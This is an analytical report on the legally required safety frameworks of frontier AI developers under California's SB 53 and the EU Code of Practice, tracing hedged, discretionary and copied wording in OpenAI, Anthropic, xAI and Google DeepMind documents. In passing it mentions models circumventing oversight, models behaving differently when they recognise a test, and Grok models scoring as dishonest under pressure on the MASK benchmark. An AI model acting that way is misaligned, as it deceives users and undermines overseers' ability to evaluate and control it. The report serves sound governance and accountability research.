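# Vague, discretionary and copied wording in the safety frameworks that frontier AI developers must publish by law

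## What the laws require developers to publish, and the words used to describe it

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which the developer of a highly capable AI model explains how it will judge whether the model could help cause a catastrophe, and what it will do if so. The early frameworks were voluntary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first in 2023, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have published one since an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Two laws now rely on such frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The European Union's AI Act works through a Code of Practice that developers may sign.

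Under both regimes, the developer writes the text itself, so it chooses whether a sentence begins "we will" or "we may". In California this choice matters legally, because the developer must follow its own framework.

### SB 53

The Act requires only large frontier developers to publish a framework. Under its definitions, reproduced in the online archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a large one if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A smaller company that passes the computing threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new model.

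The framework concerns "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines narrowly. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

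The duties themselves stand in section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on its website. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices;
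2. defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need fresh disclosures;
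7. securing unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) against unauthorized modification or transfer;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. instituting internal governance practices to ensure that all this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

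The section requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject on the list, but lets the developer decide what that approach is. On the fifth subject, for example, the developer must describe how it approaches outside assessment, but the section does not require an outside assessment before release. A sentence saying that the developer will decide case by case whether to obtain one would arguably meet the requirement.

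In its analysis for legislators at the hearing of 11 September 2025, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the bill "very light-touch" and explains that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but the committee lists that requirement among the provisions that amendments had removed to address opposition.

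Whatever force the regime has comes from the words "implement" and "comply with". A developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law and faces a civil penalty. Because each company writes the standard it must meet, it has an incentive to hedge, since the state's Attorney General can enforce more of a framework full of "we will" than one full of "we may". A lawyer reviewing a draft would almost certainly notice this incentive, though that doesn't prove that any developer has hedged because of it. When Anthropic announced its framework in December 2025, it argued that the Act ensures that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", but the value of that protection depends on how much the commitments required in the first place.

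The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The Act does not define "material modification", as Zhu points out, or require the developer to list what changed. As the section is worded, a modified framework could govern the developer's conduct for up to 30 days before the public sees it.

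The developer may redact information from what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

### The Code of Practice

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet those duties. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among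 the signatories. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed. Providers that do not sign must still meet their duties under the AI Act and demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, and is more specific than SB 53 about what the framework must contain. The developer must describe and justify its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including a set of risk tiers, and outline the safeguards each tier would require. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached, and give the assumptions behind the estimate. It must also state who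 inside the company is responsible for what, and whether input from outsiders such as governments affects its decisions to proceed.

Signatories must also implement the framework and assess it at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. The assessment covers any cases where the company did not follow its framework, and the reasons. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, whereas SB 53 requires developers to explain only why.

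The larger difference is that the full framework goes to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, rather than to the public. Signatories must give the office unredacted access within five business days of approving the text internally. They publish a summarised version only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken their safeguards. A signatory need not publish the summary if all its models qualify as no riskier than comparable models already judged safe.

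This limits what outsiders can learn about the wording of frameworks in Europe. A company's website may include a hedge that is missing from the text the AI Office holds, or the reverse, and only the AI Office can compare the two. When a company uses one document for both regimes, the public can see the framework, apart from any redactions, because California's law requires the company to publish it.

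### The documents

Two of the large developers have named a specific document as their compliance framework, the one they publish or file to meet these laws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates Anthropic's to 19 December 2025 and calls the company the first major AI developer to detail such plans. OpenAI (2026) published its own on 28 May, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect. Its announcement does not name the document the company relied on before then.

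| Developer | Document | Date | Law it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025; latest version July 2026 | SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements" |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | SB 53 and the Code of Practice |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | December 2025; revised June 2026 | SB 53: unconfirmed. Signed the Code's safety chapter |
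| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 2026 | SB 53: unconfirmed. Google signed the Code |
| Meta | Safety framework, version 2 | 2026 | SB 53: unconfirmed. Not a signatory of the Code |
| Microsoft | Safety framework, 2026 edition | 2026 | SB 53: unconfirmed. Signed the Code |

The last four rows are based on Zhu, who collected every public version of each developer's standing policy on catastrophic risk. A company that revised its policy in 2026 does not necessarily rely on that version to comply with SB 53.

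Anthropic's framework has had four versions, and according to Zhu the three earlier texts are no longer on the portal that hosts it. The framework also covers more risks than it used to. Anthropic's December announcement named cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Its Transparency Hub, updated on 23 July 2026, adds harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's announcement also lists. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover harmful manipulation, so both companies probably included it because of the European Code.

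Both companies also have a voluntary safety policy, separate from the compliance framework. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company says may go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which the company calls the foundation of its approach; the compliance framework applies the relevant parts of it to "specific regulatory obligations". On its plain wording, SB 53 obliges developers to comply with the framework that the Act requires, so this duty probably does not cover a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. Much of the research on wording concerns the voluntary policies, which are older and have more versions to compare, and its findings may not hold for the compliance frameworks.

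### Four kinds of wording

The basic unit here is the commitment, a statement of what the developer does or will do, at any strength from "must" to "may". Descriptions of the risk landscape, definitions and reports of past tests do not count. Four terms describe how a commitment can bind the developer less, or reveal less, than it first seems to.

A **hedge** weakens the verb. Anthropic's Transparency Hub introduces nine techniques for assessing risk with the words "we may employ", but the entries that follow are much firmer. The first includes the sentence "we conduct systematic evaluations at defined intervals", and a reader cannot tell whether the "may" above the list applies to it.

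A **qualifier** limits when or how far a commitment applies without changing its verb. On the same page, Anthropic states that outside evaluators work with "zero data retention" settings "when eligible", but does not explain there what makes an evaluation eligible. The phrase may well reflect an ordinary technical limit. Qualifiers are often reasonable, and the laws contain them too. "As appropriate" appears in both SB 53 and the Code. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, while SB 53 does not define the word.

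A **discretion clause** lets a developer depart from a duty or decide whether it applies. For example, Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that Zhu examined, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system of "High" or "Critical" capability (OpenAI's own grades of danger) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI can therefore depart from its safeguard commitments while keeping them all in the document, depending partly on its own judgement of what is comparable.

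**Boilerplate** is standard text that recurs across documents or repeats the law, and so reveals little about the developer's own practice. In its compliance framework, Anthropic commits to publishing a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update. Zhu finds that this commitment follows SB 53 almost word for word. The changelog goes a step beyond the statute, so even boilerplate can have a little substance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has also published ready-made text in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written as if by a hypothetical developer and draws mainly on the Code, with SB 53 among its other sources.

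### The obligation ladder

Zhu compares the strength of commitments by ranking their verbs on a four-rung scale, here called the obligation ladder. The invented sentences below apply the scale to one practice, an outside test before release, from the strongest commitment to the weakest.

1. *Must, will, commit to, or a practice stated in the present tense.* "We will obtain an outside test before release", or "We obtain an outside test before release."
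2. *Intend to, aim to, expect to.* "We aim to obtain an outside test." The developer announces a purpose and can miss it without having broken its word.
3. *May, could, consider.* "We may obtain an outside test." No conduct is inconsistent with this sentence.
4. *Recommend, encourage.* "We encourage developers to obtain outside tests." The developer urges a practice and undertakes nothing itself.

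In one revision that Zhu quotes, the rule that a safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated through red-teaming" became a rule that such cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The revision replaced a verb from the strongest level of commitment with one from the third strongest, and added a qualifier.

The scale's most debatable choice is to rank present-tense statements at the top. Zhu does this because policy documents routinely state standing commitments in the present tense, which seems right for a policy. The reasoning is less convincing under SB 53, which requires a framework that "describes" an approach. A company could argue that when it wrote "we obtain outside tests", it was describing its practice at the time and promising nothing about next year. But ranking these statements at the bottom would be worse, because a framework written wholly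 in the present tense would then contain hardly any commitments.

The ladder is a research tool without legal force, and it measures only the verb. "We will obtain an outside test where appropriate" is on the top rung, and so is "We will obtain an outside test." Zhu decided against coding obligation strength alone because most of the material changes in the collection altered something other than the verb, such as a commitment's scope, the party who must act or the consequence of a test result.

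## Close readings of hedged duties and undefined standards

A commitment with a firm verb can still leave the decision to the company because of one adjective later in the sentence. Finding such words requires a clause-by-clause reading, but outsiders have published few of these, and most have judged whole documents instead.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs changes to AI companies' safety policies, has criticised Anthropic's compliance framework on these grounds. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In her reading, it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them, so the law enforces only a "vague and discretionary" text and not Anthropic's more detailed promises. If she is right, the framework would not require Anthropic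 to do anything in particular when a model reached a higher tier.

Gallagher's verdict warrants some caution. Her article quotes no clause of the framework, and Anthropic has revised its thresholds twice since 20 March 2026, the date of the latest event the article mentions. According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, the June revision was partly meant to clarify how the company applies its threshold for AI that automates research. Gallagher also believes that Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass, but loose wording is weak evidence of that motive.

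Two other assessments reach similar conclusions in less detail. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, concludes that the companies' frameworks have become fuller but have "weak teeth", sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. Stelling, Murray, Galizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name vague commitments as one reason the frameworks do little to hold developers to account. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* catalogues what twelve developers' policies contain, not how firmly they are worded.

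### How OpenAI's wording leaves room

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* can be used to check these complaints more closely. Under the Code of Practice it is only a public summary, so the AI Office may hold a fuller text. In California, however, OpenAI must comply with the published wording.

The weakest verbs are in section 5, on outside experts. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from them, that this "may include" independent evaluators, and that it "may also rely on" commissioned research. The section has no other sentences, so OpenAI could follow it without consulting anyone. The section still arguably satisfies SB 53, which requires only a description.

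OpenAI commits more firmly to outside assessment of its computer security than of its models' dangers. In section 3, it states without any "may" that internal and external assessments, including penetration tests and SOC 2 audits (a standard type of security audit), validate its security controls. The nearest equivalent for the dangers of the model itself is in section 2.3, where OpenAI says it takes account of further evidence "such as" third-party evaluations. Under Zhu's coding rules, "such as" introduces an illustration, so the sentence does not promise a third-party evaluation.

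Qualifiers are more common than weak verbs. OpenAI uses risk tiers to estimate systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable", draws on feedback from academics and governments "where appropriate", and remediates safety incidents "as appropriate". A reader cannot tell from these phrases when the commitments lapse. OpenAI is more specific in section 4, where it lists the conditions under which it will not update its report on a model: the model's capabilities have not materially changed, the company plans to release a more capable one in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under an appendix of the Code. These exceptions are fairly generous, but an outsider could check at least the second using release dates.

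The undefined standards matter more, because the main decision, whether to deploy, depends on them. OpenAI defines the size of the harm it is concerned with, in figures close to those in SB 53, and says it estimates the probability of harm for most of its risk categories. But the framework doesn't state the probability at which OpenAI would refuse to deploy, and instead uses the phrases "acceptable levels" and "appropriate safety margins".

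An undefined standard can lead to a dispute that nobody can settle. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind commits to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that when The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations applied because the mode ran on that model. The spokesperson later added that Google had done additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that the updated mode had been running on 3.1 Pro.

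The clause, as Gallagher quotes it, does not say which kind of performance counts, so both Google and its critics could defend their positions. The jump in the score looks material in the ordinary sense, but a reasoning test does not measure dangerous capability.

Some of the discretion lies in who decides and how. In section 2.3, OpenAI describes tests with preset performance levels that signal that a model may have reached a new risk tier. The method is precise, but the framework does not give the levels. The tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a result above the level does not establish that it has. For that, OpenAI relies on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the section does not specify who makes this judgement. OpenAI writes, more cautiously, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this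 out. However, it gives this as an example of past conduct, which is not a commitment under Zhu's rules.

OpenAI also labels parts of its tier system provisional. It lists three tiers for loss of control but calls them "exploratory" outside AI self-improvement and says they may change substantially. It gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, on the grounds that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand. The missing manipulation tiers matter mainly for the Code. Loss of control also falls under SB 53, and OpenAI's legally binding text on that risk relies largely on tiers the company regards as unfinished.

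The last source of discretion is scope. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" with respect to the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It doesn't say which cases, although SB 53 requires frameworks to address internal use. The limit is in the introduction, so it narrows every later commitment about risk assessment, however firmly worded. A reader who went straight to the section on safeguards would miss it.

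### Section 2.5 of OpenAI's framework, sentence by sentence

Section 2.5, on safety mitigations, has six sentences. The table below places each on the obligation ladder and lists the words that give the developer discretion. The coding is this report's own, and another coder might place a sentence or two differently. "Residual risk" is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

| Sentence, in summary | Rung | Words that leave room |
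|---|---|---|
| 1. OpenAI implements safety mitigations | Top (present tense) | "appropriate"; "taking into account" the release strategy |
| 2. OpenAI tailors them to the model's capability and deployment | Top (present tense) | "as appropriate"; "acceptable levels" |
| 3. A model with residual risk above acceptable levels "is not deployed" without further mitigation | Top (present tense) | "acceptable risk levels"; "sufficiently minimize risk" |
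| 4. OpenAI relies on several techniques to find out whether it needs further measures | Top (present tense) | "needed"; "other techniques" |
| 5. A model within acceptable levels "may be approved" for further development and internal use, and "may be deployed" | Third by its verb, but it grants a permission | "acceptable levels"; "appropriate safety margins"; "where applicable" |
| 6. OpenAI documents why the risks are acceptable | Top (present tense) | "reasonably foreseeable"; "as available and appropriate" |

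Five of the six sentences are on the top rung. A study that scored only verbs would rate the section as very firm.

A search for "may" would not correct that impression. The word occurs three times in the section. Two are in the fifth sentence, which permits OpenAI to go ahead with a model that has passed, so they weaken no duty. The third is in the sixth sentence, where OpenAI commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "may no longer hold". That wording makes the duty more demanding. Most of the discretion lies in the adjectives "appropriate" and "acceptable", which occur four times each.

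The third sentence is the firmest, since it is the only one that forbids anything. To show that OpenAI had broken it, an official would need evidence that residual risk exceeded acceptable levels at the time of release, but the section gives no measure of "acceptable". Section 2.3, on how OpenAI decides whether to accept a risk, refers to the risk tiers in section 2.4. Those tiers describe what a model can do, but don't specify which tier would make a release unacceptable or which safeguards would make it acceptable again. So the official would probably have to find a record in which OpenAI itself had judged the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway.

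The prohibition still has some value because it bars management from overruling an adverse finding for commercial reasons, at least while the finding stands. But it does not constrain how OpenAI reaches the finding, and a company under pressure to release would presumably feel it at that stage.

The sixth sentence is less dramatic but may be more useful to an enforcer, because anyone with access to OpenAI's files could check whether it has a document explaining why it accepted the risks of a given model. The qualifiers at the end, "as available and appropriate", weaken the role of expert recommendations in that document, but they do not seem to weaken the duty to write it.

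The fourth sentence is also stronger than it looks, because its list of techniques follows the word "including". Zhu, drawing on a standard guide to interpreting legal texts, treats such a list as open to additions but guaranteeing every item it names. On that reading, OpenAI promises at least threat monitoring, monitoring tools and consultation with experts. The first two are techniques for use after release, so they can provide little information about a model that the public hasn't used yet.

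The passage also exposes a weakness in Zhu's written rule, which counts a sentence as a commitment only if the developer is its grammatical subject. The subject of the third sentence is "the model", so a literal reading of the rule would exclude the only prohibition in the section. The table includes the sentence because OpenAI decides which models it deploys. However, the passive wording ("is not deployed", "may be approved") does let OpenAI avoid naming who approves.

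OpenAI could have been more specific without any advance in the science of testing, because it already has the tiers. For example, it could have written, "We will not release a model that reaches cyber Tier 3 unless two outside teams have tried and failed to bypass its safeguards." OpenAI would still need judgement to decide whether a model had reached Tier 3, but not to decide what that required before release.

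### Comparable passages from xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

xAI has published both a framework with numerical limits and one without them. xAI (2025) dated its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework 30 December 2025, and states in it that the document complies with SB 53. It gives two criteria for deploying a system. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and it must be dishonest less than half of the time on MASK, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

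Neither number appears in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI (2026) writes that it "will only proceed" with developing, marketing or using a model if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". The verb is as firm as any in OpenAI's section 2.5, and the rule is wider, covering development and use as well as release. But xAI gives no measure of acceptability, and leaves the final decision to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but the document sets out no tiers. xAI then promises to take "appropriate measures" and lists three options that it "may" use.

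The older numbers were precise enough for outsiders to check xAI's compliance. xAI adopted the MASK criterion in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. One week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a MASK score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the result was no serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. Stein-Perlman, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, answered that the criterion applies "full stop, not conditional on capabilities or use case". Outsiders could make this case within days using only two published figures, which would be impossible with a standard like "acceptable levels".

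However, a number is not enough. Stein-Perlman notes that xAI did not say whether the model had met the misuse criterion. Outsiders could not check, because the test is internal. He objects more fundamentally to the other criterion because MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". Its limit was also lax, since a model could fail the honesty test in nearly half of all cases and still qualify. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just below the limit at 49%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) points out that xAI did not specify how a breach of its thresholds would lead to mitigation.

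Even in the December text, the opening section on scope describes the quantitative thresholds as ones xAI "may utilize", a hedge that might apply to the criteria themselves. Those criteria are written in the plain present tense, and a court would probably give more weight to their specific wording than to the general description, but xAI's lawyers could still argue that the thresholds are optional.

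Google DeepMind's wording varies in the same way between versions. In version 2.0 of its framework, a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research required progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 instead compares progress with "historical rates", according to Zhu, who quotes both. Doubling was only an example, but it told readers roughly what size of effect DeepMind had in mind, and the dates fixed the baseline. Without the figure and the dates, two people could agree on every fact about the pace of AI research and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 also refers to an "appropriate governance function" where the earlier text named three councils.

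Anthropic provides the clearest case of wording that became firmer but less specific. In version 2.2 of its voluntary policy, it committed to developing plans for security audits, and wrote that it expected these to include independent validation of its risk assessments, a sampling-based audit of its controls, and tests by well-known expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). Version 3.0 has no such passage. Zhu traces it to a sentence in the compliance framework, where Anthropic states that its security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". The newer sentence ranks higher on the ladder, because the present tense is on the first rung and "expect" is on the second. But it is much less informative, because it leaves out how often the tests happen and what a review consists of. However, SB 53 obliges Anthropic to follow the compliance framework,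 so it is hard to say whether the public gained or lost by the change.

All of these companies can be precise about deadlines. OpenAI will assess its framework at least once every 12 months and publish changes and justifications for material updates within 30 days. xAI will carry out a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. The laws require some of these deadlines, so they are less of a concession, but they still help an enforcer because a missed date is easy to prove. However, a developer can meet every deadline without having made any checkable promise about how dangerous a model it would release.

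### The case for flexible wording

Developers and several independent researchers have reasons to think precise commitments would often be a mistake. The most obvious reason is that the tests are immature. OpenAI writes that it is still early in working out how to assess manipulation. xAI says realistic evaluations for loss of control are difficult to construct, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Stelling and colleagues criticise the frameworks but accept that weak results may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear safety.

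Fixed tests also go out of date or turn out to measure the wrong thing. If Stein-Perlman is right about the MASK benchmark, for example, xAI committed itself, in a legally binding framework, to a score that has little bearing on catastrophe. A commitment to use the best available test might have been safer, though much harder to enforce.

A less familiar argument is that rigid thresholds can distort the measurements they depend on. Holden Karnofsky helped to design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, whose binding commitments meant that finding a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very costly slowdown. He says, in a passage quoted by Gallagher, that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, if a fixed consequence makes a company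 less honest in judging whether a threshold has been crossed, the rule is less precise than it looks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

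The law itself is designed to be flexible. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, praised it for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has said that the lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher thinks he is probably right that policymakers should not write technical standards, but argues that the companies should not write them either. She points to US accounting, where an expert nonprofit board sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

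*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the Act as relying on developers to design and carry out suitable risk management, since they hold much of the technical expertise, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The report treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice for California to make during implementation. This defence holds only if officials can verify what developers claim. An official can verify that a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, but if a developer claims only that the risk was acceptable, the official can check little beyond whether someone at the company said so.

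SB 53 leaves choices such as thresholds to the developer, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. A developer can still write down exactly what it has chosen, as xAI did in December 2025. So although the law's design explains why no official dictated a number to OpenAI, it doesn't explain why OpenAI published none for the risks it would accept.

The table below applies the remaining arguments, that tests are immature and that they become outdated, to ten of the phrases from OpenAI's framework. The verdicts are original to this report.

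| Wording in OpenAI's framework | Do immature or ageing tests explain it? |
|---|---|
| Safety mitigations that are "appropriate" | Yes |
| Estimates of risk "where appropriate and practicable" | Yes |
| "Holistic judgment" on whether a model has reached a threshold | Yes |
| "Exploratory" tiers for loss of control | Yes |
| "Acceptable levels" of residual risk | Partly |
| "Appropriate safety margins" | Partly |
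| "May solicit" input from outside experts | No |
| Expert recommendations "as available and appropriate" | No |
| Internal use covered "in some cases" | No |
| A retrospective after an incident "if needed" | No |

The defence works well for the first four. No one can list the right safeguards for a model that does not exist yet, and test results can conflict in ways that take judgement to resolve. A company that presented unfinished tiers as settled would mislead its readers.

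The defence justifies omitting a probability from definitions of acceptable risk and safety margins, because nobody can reliably calculate the chance that a given model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack, and a made-up figure would help no one. But a developer can define acceptability by other means, such as the tier a model has reached and the safeguards it must have at that tier.

The remaining four phrases have little to do with the state of testing. If anything, uncertain tests are a reason to consult outsiders more often. The eighth phrase has a practical excuse, since experts are sometimes unavailable, but OpenAI could commit to recording when that happens. OpenAI could also list the internal uses that the framework covers without measuring anything, though it might want to redact parts of the list. Its incident plan already includes a procedure for determining severity, so the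 company could promise a retrospective for every incident above a stated level.

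## Close readings of rights to depart from the framework or rewrite it

A precise commitment can bind a developer very little if another clause suspends it when a competitor behaves badly, if the developer can rewrite it, or if it appears only in a policy that the law does not enforce.

### Clauses tied to competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI both worry that a careful developer could hold back a dangerous model while a rival releases an equally dangerous one without protections. The careful developer would fall behind its rival, and the public would be hardly any safer. Each company has provided for this situation in its voluntary safety policy.

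OpenAI's provision is section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025. The framework's basic rule is strict. If a model has "High" capability, meaning that it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. Section 4.3 lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires in a given area, such as cybersecurity, if it can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has developed or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if:

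1. it assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
2. it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
3. it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements" in response to a rival. In OpenAI's announcement of the framework update, the next sentence sets out the conditions for doing so. Without that sentence, the statement makes the clause sound looser than it is.

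Still, some of these conditions restrain OpenAI more than others. Outsiders could easily check whether it had acknowledged an adjustment. But OpenAI is most likely to use the clause when a rival lacks safeguards, and then almost any safeguard would fulfill the promise to stay more protective than the rival. The main restraint is therefore the assessment of overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself. GovAI, discussing an older Anthropic clause, points out that a company that may proceed if it adds little risk has an incentive to argue that the increase is small, even when it isn't. If several developers had such a clause, they could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

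Section 4.2 also allows competitors' behaviour to affect OpenAI's decisions, but less openly. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it must consider is "the baseline risk from other deployments", including what other companies have released and how they protect it. The section does not require OpenAI to announce that this factor made a difference, or to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The framework doesn't say that any real reduction in safeguards must go through section 4.3, though one could argue that it should, since that section deals with the subject specifically.

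OpenAI's compliance framework has no competitor clause, so in California the company could not cite section 4.3 as an exception to its rule against deploying models with unacceptable risk. But it may not need an exception, because the compliance framework leaves "acceptable levels" undefined. OpenAI could take a rival's unprotected model into account when deciding what is acceptable, without having to meet any of the conditions in section 4.3.

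Whereas OpenAI starts with a requirement that it may relax, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits Anthropic to delay in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

In one situation, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument for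 the model's safety. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their overall reduction of risk.

Neither duty covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is arguably the most dangerous case. Because of the word "all", a single careless rival removes the duty to match the others. Uncertainty also favours proceeding, since Anthropic must delay only on "clear" or "strong" evidence. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

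The previous version was firmer. In a passage that Zhu pairs with the new clause, Anthropic said it would pause training a model comparable in capability to one that required its ASL-3 security standard, a defined set of protections, until that standard was in place. But this promise was conditional too. According to GovAI, the original 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent mitigations. The exception was in a footnote, and GovAI thinks many readers believed the pause was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

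Anthropic says it made the change because some of its unilateral commitments were unrealistic. It argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet. In the announcement quoted by Zhu, Anthropic says it wants commitments that are "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". GovAI reports that Karnofsky, who led the revision, claims that security standards such as RAND Security Level 5 aren't currently possible. If so, a company that promised to meet such a standard before going further would in effect have to stop.

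GovAI accepts that the collective action problem is real but thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. It adds that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed others to act. Gallagher quotes a harsher view from Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns.

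GovAI's most practical objection is that Anthropic could have made more commitments that do not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Competition may explain why a company won't promise to stop alone, but it is a much weaker reason to avoid a staffing commitment. Anthropic did add one procedural check, which applies if it proceeds partly because its model adds little to the risk that others already create. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must then approve the report that explains the decision. According to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.1 also clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, which does not require it to pause.

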